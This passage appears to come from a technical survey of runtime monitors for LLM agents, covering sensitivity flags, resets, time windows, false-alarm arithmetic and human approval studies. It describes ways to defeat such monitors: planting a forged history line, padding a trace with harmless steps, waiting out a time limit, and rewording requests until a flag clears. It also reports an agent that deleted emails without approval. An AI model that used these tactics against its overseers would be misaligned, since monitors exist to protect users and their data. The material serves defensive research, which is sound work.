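Taken literally, the box at the front of all four formulas adds a second sticky flag. It requires the condition to hold at every step, so one forbidden attempt to send makes the formula false for good, even if the monitor stopped the email. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a monitor that records attempts and blocks whenever its formula is false will then refuse every later request. A better gate checks only whether the current call is acceptable given the history. When Ferrando tested such a gate, it let a public report go out after refusing a secret one. Restarting the monitor after each refusal would also end the deadlock, but it could erase an approval or a revocation that later decisions depend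 on.

### Limits in steps and in seconds

Nearly all the published work on time limits for agents concerns approvals, and its lessons don't carry over to sensitivity flags. Compare the two rules:

□(send → ◆[0,w] approved)
□(send → ¬◆[0,w] sensitive)

Shortening the window makes the first rule stricter, because approvals expire sooner, but it makes the second looser, because the sensitive-data flag clears sooner. The rules differ only by the "not", which makes a window that is too short the dangerous mistake in the second rule, rather than one that is too long, as in the first.

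The unit used to measure age also matters. Ferrando built a monitor that permits a repair only if an approval is at most six steps old and a backup at most three. It gave the right answer for all 35 combinations of ages around those limits. But the monitor counts only the events that reach it as steps, so if developers later filter out diagnostic events, an old approval looks newer than it is.

Filtering events out of the trace is safe for a sensitivity flag, because it makes an old reading look recent and the block lasts longer. In the worked trace, a monitor that ignored public reads would have counted the payroll reading as two steps old at the send, and blocked the send. Extra events are dangerous because they make a recent reading look old, which can end the block too soon. Agents can usually add steps by doing harmless things, and a step limit is unsafe wherever they can.

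Measuring the time limit in seconds avoids that problem if the agent can't influence the clock, but the agent can still wait out any limit that expires while it has access to the data. For example, an agent that sits idle over a weekend still has the payroll data on Monday, after a 48-hour flag has expired.

### Limits by session, conversation or resource

A limit can also be tied to a unit of work, most commonly the session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so restrictions that depend on what the agent has read are reset.

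That is sound only if the data could not be anywhere outside the context. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that checks an agent's effects at the system boundary, covers files much as Tether does. Any location the agent writes to inherits the combined labels of everything the agent read beforehand. A new session can therefore safely begin with the flag off, because opening a file that carries the sensitive label turns it on again.

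As with windows, a narrower scope makes approval rules safer but can make sensitivity flags less safe. Ferrando tested a rule that an incident report may go out only after someone has approved that incident. With a separate history for each incident, the monitor stopped all six unsafe reports and released both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, an approval for incident A released the report on incident B. But if a sensitivity flag is limited to one conversation, reading payroll data in the conversation with the accountant doesn't restrict the conversation with the caterer. This is harmless only if nothing passes between the two conversations, so they can't share a context, memory store or working files.

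Limits by resource are the most natural of the three for correcting a false label, and the per-item rule is one of them. But they have to be attached to the data the agent has read, because a limit on the tool or the recipient of a pending email doesn't account for what the agent might put in the email.

### Expiry leaves the data where it was

When a conversation gets too long, many agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction, but sensitive data can remain in the summary. The summarizer in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) has instructions to preserve exact filenames, recipients, account numbers, amounts and dates. The agent needs these details to resume its work, but they are also the ones most likely to be confidential.

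Heavy compression doesn't reliably remove them either. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model condensed 2,000 pharmacology facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions on 20 of them. It got 40% right and replied that the remaining facts were no longer available. With only 20 questions, this is a rough estimate, but ordinary summaries are much less compressed and probably keep more.

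Compaction may lose restrictions more often than it loses data. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent whose user had told it not to act on an inbox until instructed. The summary omitted this condition, and the agent deleted ten emails without approval. On one of the study's test sets, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived under any setting. The monitor should therefore store the flag in its own records, because a flag written into the conversation can disappear while the account number it protects remains.

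A monitor also cannot clear a flag just because the agent has moved on to other things. The software in *Agent libOS* never drops a label merely because the model seems not to have used the labeled part of its context.

### When a time limit is justified

A clock is the right tool in at least three cases, but none of them calls for a plain ◆[0,w] on sensitive readings.

Some secrets, like the company's list of closing days, have a publication date. A window that starts when the agent reads the secret can end before or after that date. The per-item reset fits better here, with publication of the list generating clear(closing list). Because the reset depends on publication rather than the planned date, it still works if the company postpones the announcement.

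Approvals should expire too. If the manager allows one email to the caterer before noon, the block returns at noon, so a mistake in the time limit causes a delay rather than a leak. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) discusses whether information that has been released once may flow again after the permission ends, using the example of a reader whose online magazine subscription runs out, and finds both answers in the research literature. If the caterer remembers being told Friday, repeating it at one o'clock reveals nothing new. But the agent may have the wrong address by then, and asking the manager again takes little effort.

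Finally, verified removal can justify a time limit. Suppose every place from which the agent can read (context, files, memory, logs) provably deletes its contents, and everything derived from them, within 30 days. A flag that lapses after 30 days is then sound, but one that lapses after a day is not, because the agent may still be able to read the data. Since deletion is what makes it safe to clear the flag, it would be better still to trigger the *clear* from the deletion record.

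### Windows and resets in two agent monitors

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most complete language for such rules in a working agent monitor. The language is built in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Its three operators on the past are PREVIOUS (the condition held at the preceding relevant event), ONCE and SINCE. Each can have a time window, and a policy can restrict each to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource.

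Sankar and colleagues prove that the running program evaluates these operators correctly. In the proof, they take the history in reverse, newest event first. This turns SINCE into the ordinary "until" of temporal logic, so they can use an existing library for it. A window on SINCE limits how long ago the starting event can have happened, so a single formula can express "a sensitive reading in the last hour, not cleared since".

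This language can express the permanent flag, the global reset and the window directly. The per-item rule looks more awkward, because scoping by resource selects earlier events about the resource in the pending call, and that resource is an email, not the payroll file. A policy author would probably have to write a custom test over the whole history, which the system permits.

LEANGUARD's own policies apply time windows to permissions. A sensitive write needs an unused confirmation that is no more than ten minutes old, and grants of access have start and end dates. In the published trials that included the confirmation rule, the agents had no confirmations, so the ten-minute limit never affected a decision. Rules about order did affect decisions in a separate set of customer-service tasks, where 411 of the 1,702 calls LEANGUARD stopped came too early or in the wrong sequence, mostly because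 the agent hadn't yet identified the customer or read the record. Neither set of tests involved a sensitivity flag. The proof shows only that the monitor computes a window correctly, so it would hold even if the window were far too short.

ContrAgent, a monitor by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, includes a rule close to a reset: after the agent reads untrusted content, a send requires a new confirmation. The formula they give for it is

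(¬send U confirm) ∨ □¬send

Here φ U ψ means that ψ eventually happens and φ holds at every step until then. The whole line means that the agent either sends nothing before a confirmation or never sends anything. *AgentLTL* (2026), another framework for checking agents' traces, has a single operator, "weak until", for this combination.

The formula is weaker than the sentence it stands for, because it has no term for the untrusted reading. One confirmation at nine in the morning satisfies it for the rest of the session, however many outside pages the agent opens later. It also demands a confirmation from an agent that has read nothing untrusted. A version that matches the sentence is

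□(send → ¬(¬confirm S untrusted))

This is the global reset, with *confirm* in place of *clear*. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent caught a short trace that breaks the rule, but a trace with no confirmation at all breaks both versions and can't reveal the difference. The useful test is a confirmation, then an untrusted reading, then a send. (ContrAgent also has a measurement called "Since", which is just the time elapsed after an event and has nothing to do with the logical operator.)

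Even the corrected version has the same flaw as every global reset. If the agent has read two untrusted pages and the user looks at only one before confirming, the confirmation covers both.

### What replayed traces can test

The October 2026 study by Kekatos and colleagues is the largest attempt to run rules of this family on existing recordings. They converted each run in three public collections of agent runs into a list of labeled events and gave the lists to MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic. No agent or model ran during the test, so the results are repeatable but can't show how an agent would behave after a block.

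Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. The main set of recorded traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and documents an agent reads. On runs by GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and in 36 of 123 runs without any attack (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rate without an attack was 79.2% for banking tasks and 11.1% for travel. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this blunt could sort runs for human review but shouldn't block anything.

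The 29.3% rate comes from applying approval rules to recordings in which nobody could have given approval, so the rules fire on every risky action. It does not measure how often sensitivity labels are false. The rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across four ways of assigning tools to categories.

In Xiao and colleagues' replay of AgentDojo, ContrAgent wrongly blocked only 0.8% of legitimate work and reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Much of that precision comes from the benchmark, because the rules took their list of legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which an office would not have for future emails.

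The missing approvals turned out to be the most informative result. Kekatos and colleagues counted them in each collection, and added a fourth, τ-bench, whose customer-service agents must ask the user before changing anything:

| Collection | User messages per run | Runs with an approval before the action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC (multi-step attacks) | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

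An AgentDojo user states the task once and sends no further messages, so nobody has a chance to approve a proposed action, and better record-keeping wouldn't change that.

Because of the same gap, these recordings can't test reset rules. On a trace without any *clear* event, ¬clear S sensitive is true exactly when the permanent flag, ◆sensitive, is true. The per-item rule also reduces to the permanent flag. All three would get the same score on these recordings, even if they behave differently in an office where someone can answer a request.

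Time-window rules can't be tested on the three attack collections either, because none of them records when events happened. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs to show the timed rules. In one, a data export passes 12 hours after consent, fails at 48 hours, and passes again after fresh consent. Another log describes an imaginary building where a high temperature setting is acceptable only if maintenance has started and not yet ended. This rule uses "since" in the same form as the global reset. On that log, MonPoly flagged all six violations and passed all seven proper actions.

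These examples show that the operators do what their definitions say. They don't measure how a windowed sensitivity flag performs in the field, including how often it would lapse too early and how many false blocks it would prevent. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, the session, the object concerned and an approval number. A test of reset rules would need those fields, a record of each correction, and the true sensitivity of each item to tell whether each flag was cleared correctly.

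### Planted history and the "clear" event

A rule that depends on past events is only as reliable as the record of them, and outsiders may be able to write to that record. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with a more precise banking rule, which fires only on a transfer to a payee who hasn't appeared in the account data before. Used alone, the rule reduced the firing rate on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

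They then added one line to each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the account records. In 94.0% of 403 banking runs, the check accepted the planted line as history and no longer flagged the run. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs. The added line worked without deceiving any model, because the monitor accepted anything in the right format. When the same details appeared in ordinary prose, the check ignored them and the verdict never changed.

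The repaired check accepts a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This reduced the failures to zero in both groups without changing the detection rate or the number of false alarms. The result holds for the kinds of planted line tested, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool being queried. The original and repaired checks gave identical results on clean runs, so testing without an attacker would not have shown any difference between them.

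A forged *clear* would do more damage than a forged payee entry, because a payee entry exempts only transfers to one account, while a single *clear* under the global reset exempts everything the agent has read so far. The same repair seems to apply to both. The monitor should accept clear(d) only as the answer to a reset request that it opened for item *d*, and only through a channel that neither the agent nor any tool result can write to. A lookup returns at the next step, but a reviewer may take hours, so the monitor has to match answers to requests by a unique request number rather than by the order of events. These checks establish that the answer is genuine. Robust declassification also requires that planted text didn't prompt the request or influence what the reviewer saw.

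A false *clear* can also happen without an attacker. In the early version of the software, the faulty "ack" pattern misclassified 595 ordinary Slack calls as approvals, and each one disabled every later rule in its run. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed the pattern, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The per-item rule would limit the damage to one item per false *clear*, but it wouldn't stop a genuine reviewer from clearing the payroll file by mistake.

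## Calculating what a reset does to false alarms and missed leaks

Every flag and every *clear* rests on a judgment that can be wrong. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) proves that its temporal-logic monitor never reports a false violation, but only if its labeler is perfect. The language models used as labelers in the paper were right 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and task. With labelers like these, some flags will be false and some resets will expose real secrets, and basic probability gives an estimate of how many.

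### How small errors accumulate over a session

Let *a* be the labeler's false-positive rate, the chance that it marks a harmless read as sensitive. The flag stays off through a harmless session only if the labeler gets every read right. It gets one right with probability 1 − a, so if its errors are independent, it gets *n* in a row right with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Therefore

P(false flag after n harmless reads) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

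With a = 1% and n = 50, 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605, so the chance of a false flag is 39.5%.

| False-positive rate per read | 10 reads | 50 reads | 200 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

To keep false flags to 5% of 50-read sessions, the labeler can wrongly mark only about one harmless read in a thousand.

This calculation is a small case of a general method from Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They use a classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class, to build a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Standard software then computes how likely the system is to satisfy a temporal-logic rule. The sticky flag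 needs only two states, "off" and "on". Each harmless read moves it from "off" to "on" with probability *a*, and nothing moves it back. A reset allows the flag to turn off again, but it may then turn off when it should stay on. Badithela and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a simulated car that had to stop only for pedestrians. Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians caused more needless stops, so no single setting was best for both requirements.

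A window that covers only the last ten reads lowers the chance of a false flag at any one moment to 9.6%. The chance of at least one false flag during the 50 reads is still 39.5%, but each one now lapses after ten reads.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect in models that score each step of an agent's run, counting a false alarm if any step of a successful run crossed the threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of test questions, a threshold meant to allow 40% false alarms produced 60%. One of the paper's remedies is to set the threshold using the worst score in each successful run, which works even if the scores within a run are correlated. A developer could do the same with the highest sensitivity score in each of a set of harmless sessions. By the paper's formula, the developer would need at least 59 such sessions to be 95% confident that no more than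 5% of harmless sessions will raise a flag.

The stricter threshold also misses more. On HotpotQA, it reduced false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failed runs, down from 84%. A more elaborate test that uses the whole sequence of scores did much better, catching 78% of failed runs with 31% false alarms. In a sensitivity labeler, missing more detections would leave more secrets unflagged.

### An illustrative office

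This example uses 10,000 sessions of the office agent, with 50 reads in each. In 5% of the sessions, exactly one read is sensitive. The labeler wrongly marks 1% of harmless reads as sensitive and misses 10% of sensitive ones. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

- Of the 9,500 harmless sessions, 39.5% get a false flag, which is 3,752 sessions.
- In the 500 sensitive sessions, the flag stays off only if the labeler misses the sensitive read (10%) and marks none of the other 49 (0.99⁴⁹ = 61.1%). That happens in 500 × 0.10 × 0.611 = 31 sessions, and the other 469 get a flag.
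- In total, about 4,220 sessions have a flag, or 42%. Only 469 of those, about 11%, contain sensitive data.

So about eight flags in nine are false, even though the labeler correctly classifies 99% of harmless reads and 90% of sensitive ones. This happens because sensitive sessions are rare and the labeler has 50 chances to make a mistake in each harmless one.

Benchmarks can hide this effect because they usually contain far more bad runs than an office would see. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of the runs a detector flagged had failed, but so had 144 of the 165 runs in the test. The main threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of good runs. If only 5% of runs failed, a detector that caught every failure would flag 5 bad runs and 9.5 good ones per 100 on average, so only 34% of its flags would be correct. Yan, Gao and colleagues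 (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false across four tests of agent safety monitors. For the same reason, that range does not predict the share in a particular office.

Yan and colleagues also found that false and genuine alarms often get similar scores, so moving the threshold can't separate them cleanly. A second check needs some other information or ability. Suppose one exists that clears 95% of false flags and 10% of true ones. (Measured rates for stronger models come in a later section.)

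| Sessions, out of 10,000 | Before the second check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but blocked | 3,752 (37.5%) | 188 (1.9%) |
| Sensitive and flagged | 469 (4.7%) | 422 (4.2%) |
| Sensitive with no flag | 31 (0.31%) | 78 (0.78%) |

The check removes about 3,565 wrong blocks but wrongly clears 47 flags. Users would notice a large improvement, but nobody would see that the number of unguarded sensitive sessions had grown two and a half times.

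### When clearing a flag is worth the risk

Whether that trade is a good one depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is true, B the cost of a wrong block and L the cost of a leak. Clearing the flag costs pL on average, and keeping it costs (1 − p)B. Clearing is cheaper when

pL < (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

L has to be an average over all wrongful clearings, including those in which no data leaks. If a leak does as much harm as 1,000 wrong blocks but only one wrongful clearing in 20 leads to a leak, L is 50 wrong blocks.

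In the example, the second check clears 47 true flags and 3,565 false ones, so p is about 1.3%. The condition is equivalent to L/B < (1 − p)/p, where the right side is 3,565/47, or about 76. Clearing is therefore worthwhile only if L is less than about 76 times B.

The same calculation shows when the second check is worth running. Without it, p is 11%, so clearing every flag is better if L is less than about 8 wrong blocks. If the check upholds a flag, p rises to 69%, and clearing is better only if L is less than about 0.44 of a wrong block. The result can change the decision only when L is between 0.44 and 76 wrong blocks. Above 76, the flag should stay on regardless of the result.

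A ratio above 76 is easy to imagine for the payroll file but probably not for minutes of a routine meeting, so a single threshold for all data would be too lax for payroll or too strict for minutes. The formula also adds together harms to different people. A blocked email affects the manager, but leaked salaries harm the employees, which is a reason not to let the manager alone choose the ratio.

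### Correlated errors

The accumulation formula treats each read as an independent chance of error, but real errors cluster. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model that checks agents' tool calls and a manual analysis of the model's 307 false positives on benchmarks. Of these, 134 (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

Clustering greatly changes how many sessions are affected. If the labeler always gives the same answer for the same document, a session whose 50 reads are all of one document has a 1% chance of a false flag. The chance rises to 9.6% if the reads are spread across ten documents, and to 39.5% across 50. Whatever the correlation, it cannot exceed n × a, which is 50% here. Clustered errors therefore affect fewer sessions, but they affect the same ones repeatedly. An agent that reads the mislabeled holiday calendar every morning hits the same block every day, which the average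 rate does not show.

Correlation between the two labelers has a different effect here than in the usual arrangement, where any one of several checks can block. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formulas for independent checks in that arrangement, in which the miss rates multiply and two false-positive rates *a* and *b* combine to 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). A second check that can clear flags reverses this. Sensitive data loses its protection if either labeler misses it, and a false block remains only if both wrongly label the data sensitive.

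In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) gave 560 agent actions that should be blocked to several language-model judges and to a set of 174 text-matching rules. Two of the judges missed 59 actions each, and 29 of those misses were shared, compared with about six if their errors had been independent. In the usual arrangement, this overlap means the pair misses 5.2% of the actions instead of the predicted 1.1%.

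Now suppose one judge could overrule the other's blocks. The first judge stopped 501 actions, and the second missed 30 of those, so it would wrongly release 6.0%. If their errors were independent, it would release 10.5%. The rules and the same second judge had only seven misses in common, close to what independence predicts. The rules stopped 485 actions, of which the judge would release 52, or 10.7%. Independence, which is valuable in a stack of blocking checks, leads to more wrongful clearings when the second check can overrule the first. (Yang's test covers dangerous actions rather than sensitive files, so the percentages may not carry over.)

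A second labeler that is similar to the first isn't necessarily better. One that always agreed with the first would never clear any flag, true or false. If correlated errors meant that the second check in the example cleared only 50% of false flags, 1,876 harmless sessions would stay blocked. With wrongful clearings still at 10%, clearing flags would be worthwhile only if L was below 40 wrong blocks, instead of 76.

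A stronger model may well share the weaker one's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. A yes-or-no label has only one wrong answer, so the 60% doesn't apply directly, but the trend is a reason not to assume that a better model's errors are independent of the weaker one's.

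Adding more labelers has a limit too. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a framework for layered safeguards, proves that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of a failure that affects them all. The same reasoning applies to false flags. If every labeler sees that the calendar came from behind a login and treats that as proof that it is private, adding labelers only repeats the mistake. Fetching the calendar without logging in would provide new evidence.

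The second check should be tested on flags that the first labeler raised. A general sample of documents includes many easy cases that never reach the second check, so testing on it can badly overstate how many false flags the check will clear.

### Repeated requests and chosen inputs

The 10% wrongful-clearing rate is for one request. If an agent can ask again after a refusal, and each answer is independent, the chance that at least one of five requests succeeds on a true flag is

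1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

In the example, allowing up to five requests for every flag would raise the number of sensitive sessions with no flag from 78 to about 223. Nearly all false flags would clear, but most clear on the first request anyway.

The requests are not equally informative. A check that clears 95% of false flags on each attempt seldom refuses one twice, so the flags that remain after two refusals are mostly true:

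| Flag cleared on | True flags cleared | False flags cleared | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 47 | 3,565 | 1.3% |
| Second request | 42 | 178 | 19% |
| Third request | 38 | 9 | 81% |

A flag cleared on the third request, after two refusals, is cleared wrongly four times out of five, but a system that doesn't record refusals would treat that clearing like any other. The monitor should count each refusal as evidence that the flag is true, and pass any further request to someone with new information.

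Repeated requests raise the risk if the labeler's answers are independent, but not if it always gives the same answer to the same text. The agent can change the text, though, for example by rewording its explanation or splitting a file into parts. Each variation is then a partly new attempt, so the true risk is between 10% and 41%, or higher if the agent learns from each refusal.

The average rates are even less useful when an adversary chooses the input. In Yang's test, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions overall but 52.9% of those in a collection from a domain they weren't written for, even though no one was trying to evade them. Yang warns that the results are averages over fixed collections and do not describe the worst case.

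An attack also changes the base rate. The 1.3% figure applies to requests from ordinary work, where most flags are false. An attacker who wants the payroll file makes requests only when the agent has read it, so p is close to 100% among those requests and almost every clearing is wrong. No threshold based on average p protects against this. Keeping outside text away from the reset decision, as robust declassification requires, helps more here than improving the labeler's average accuracy.

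### Comparing resets with other fixes

This table roughly compares the alternatives for the same office. It assumes that the agent tries to send an email at the end of the session, that the sensitive read is equally likely to be any of the 50 reads, that the agent still has the contents of the sensitive read, and that all errors are independent.

| Design | Harmless sessions blocked | Sensitive sessions with no flag |
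|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | 37.5% | 0.31% |
| Window of ten reads | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| Second check on the session's flag | 1.9% | 0.78% |
| Second check on each marked item | 2.3% | 0.93% |
| Permanent flag, false-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.48% |
| Permanent flag, false-positive rate cut to 0.04% | 1.9% | 0.49% |

The percentages are shares of all sessions. The window does worse than the second check in both columns because it drops true flags as readily as false ones.

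Improving the first labeler looks best. At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, it blocks as few harmless sessions as the second check and leaves 0.49% of sessions unguarded instead of 0.78%. A 25-fold cut in false marks would be difficult, but the labeler's miss rate could rise from 10% to nearly 16% before it left as many sessions unguarded as the second check does. Given the overlapping scores that Yan and colleagues found, a developer probably can't achieve that cut by moving a threshold. Correcting specific causes of false marks is more promising. Exempting a list of known public sources from the default for tools behind a login would remove the calendar's false label from every future session without affecting how the labeler treats payroll.

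Even this improvement raises the share of unguarded sessions from 0.31% to 0.49%. In 19 of the 500 sensitive sessions, the labeler misses the secret but wrongly marks something else, so the original flag protects the secret by accident. Any method that removes false marks, however accurate, also removes that protection. For the same reason, checking each marked item leaves more sessions unguarded than the session-level check, which the example assumed would clear 10% of flags in sensitive sessions.

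Separate flags for each item prevent the wrongful clearings that a single "clear" button can cause. In 175 of the 500 sensitive sessions, the labeler correctly marks the secret but also wrongly marks at least one harmless item. If a manager pressed the button for the harmless item in all 175, that would cause almost four times as many wrongful clearings as the second check's errors. Separate flags require some extra work, because about 23% of falsely flagged harmless sessions contain two or more false marks, and each needs its own correction.

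An automatic reset would be much worse. Alamdari and colleagues include a version of their monitor that returns to its starting state after each violation, so that one noisy label doesn't count as a permanent violation. This suits an auditor who wants to count violations in a log. But if the monitor were used to block the office agent's emails, it would stop the first email after the agent read the payroll file, then clear its flag and allow the second.

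Resets also make the monitor more vulnerable to errors in the trace. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies which temporal rules stay reliable when events go missing, repeat, change or arrive out of order. A permanent flag gives the same result if two reads before an email arrive in the wrong order. A global reset may give a different result when events arrive out of order, because a late *clear* can also erase a read that came after the manager's decision.

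Some monitors can treat a doubtful input as unknown instead of guessing its value. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) treats the rule as a formula with unknowns, which the monitor solves further as observations arrive. For the office agent, the flag could be "calendar is sensitive or payroll is sensitive", with both parts unknown at first. Proof that the calendar is public would leave only the payroll part. Until someone determines whether payroll is sensitive, the monitor can keep blocking without recording a guess as a fact.

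## Experiments and usage data on human review

In most agent products, the user decides whether a blocked call goes through by answering a prompt, which makes the user the second check in the calculations above. Researchers have mostly measured how people approve commands and other agent actions, not how they judge sensitivity labels, so the evidence on flags is indirect.

### What a reviewer decides and needs to see

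When the monitor blocks the email to the caterer, the office manager could respond in three ways.

| Decision | Question | What the screen must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one message | May this text go to this recipient? | The exact text and attachments, the recipient, and the marked items behind them | This email goes out, and the flag stays |
| Correct one label | Is this item really sensitive? | The item, its source, who can already read it, and why the labeler marked it | The agent may send this item to anyone |
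| Clear the session | Is everything the agent still holds safe to send to anyone? | Every marked item, and every note, summary or memory derived from one | All restrictions so far end |

The manager can judge a short email in seconds. The calendar's label is also easy to judge if the screen shows the reason for it, such as "This tool requires a login," instead of only the word "sensitive," because the reason points to the likely mistake. To clear the session responsibly, the manager would have to read everything the agent has kept since the morning, and few people would do that.

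*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing information matters. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

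| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

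Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The linked display may help further, but each display had only 20 users, and the adjusted difference between the last two rows (7.9 percentage points) has a 95% interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. A payroll figure that reaches an email through a summary and then a note follows such a chain.

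### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its permission prompts with a classifier that blocks risky actions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

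The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
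| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the person could block a command, together they would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

With a reset, by contrast, the person can overrule a block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 85%. If their approval had been enough to release a command, only 137 of the 1,053 (13%) would have stayed blocked. The testers didn't know that a classifier had blocked these commands, and a warning might have made them more careful. Even so, the result is a reason not to let people override an automatic check with a quick click.

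An approval at these rates is very weak evidence about whether a flag is true. In the illustrative office, 11% of flagged sessions contained sensitive data. Suppose the manager clears 85% of true flags, matching the testers' rate, and 97% of false ones, matching the overall approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. About 10% of the cleared flags would still be true, only about one percentage point lower than before the review.

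The testers also blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% of those that appeared early. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose the moment for each swap, so the people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

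The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Every swapped command was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore also needs the classifier's error rate on harmless actions, which the next section covers.

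It is also unclear how well results on commands apply to sensitivity labels. A careful reader can see the danger in a destructive command, but may not be able to tell from the text of a list of closing days that it is confidential. But an office manager probably knows the company's documents better than a hired tester knows an unfamiliar codebase.

People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the simplest display. But half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and each person made only 12 decisions. People probably check more carefully when they expect problems, and a manager who sees mostly false flags has little reason to expect them.

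### Habit in everyday approvals

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The 39% shows that users do object to some requests, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan for being a poor way to do the job.

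Anthropic also compared production sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

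Independent studies also find that people often approve actions without reading them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, and 21% said so about reading secrets or other sensitive files. The share who often approved something without close review was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code (61%, against 67% of the others). It was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice (70%, against 43% of the rest). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve.

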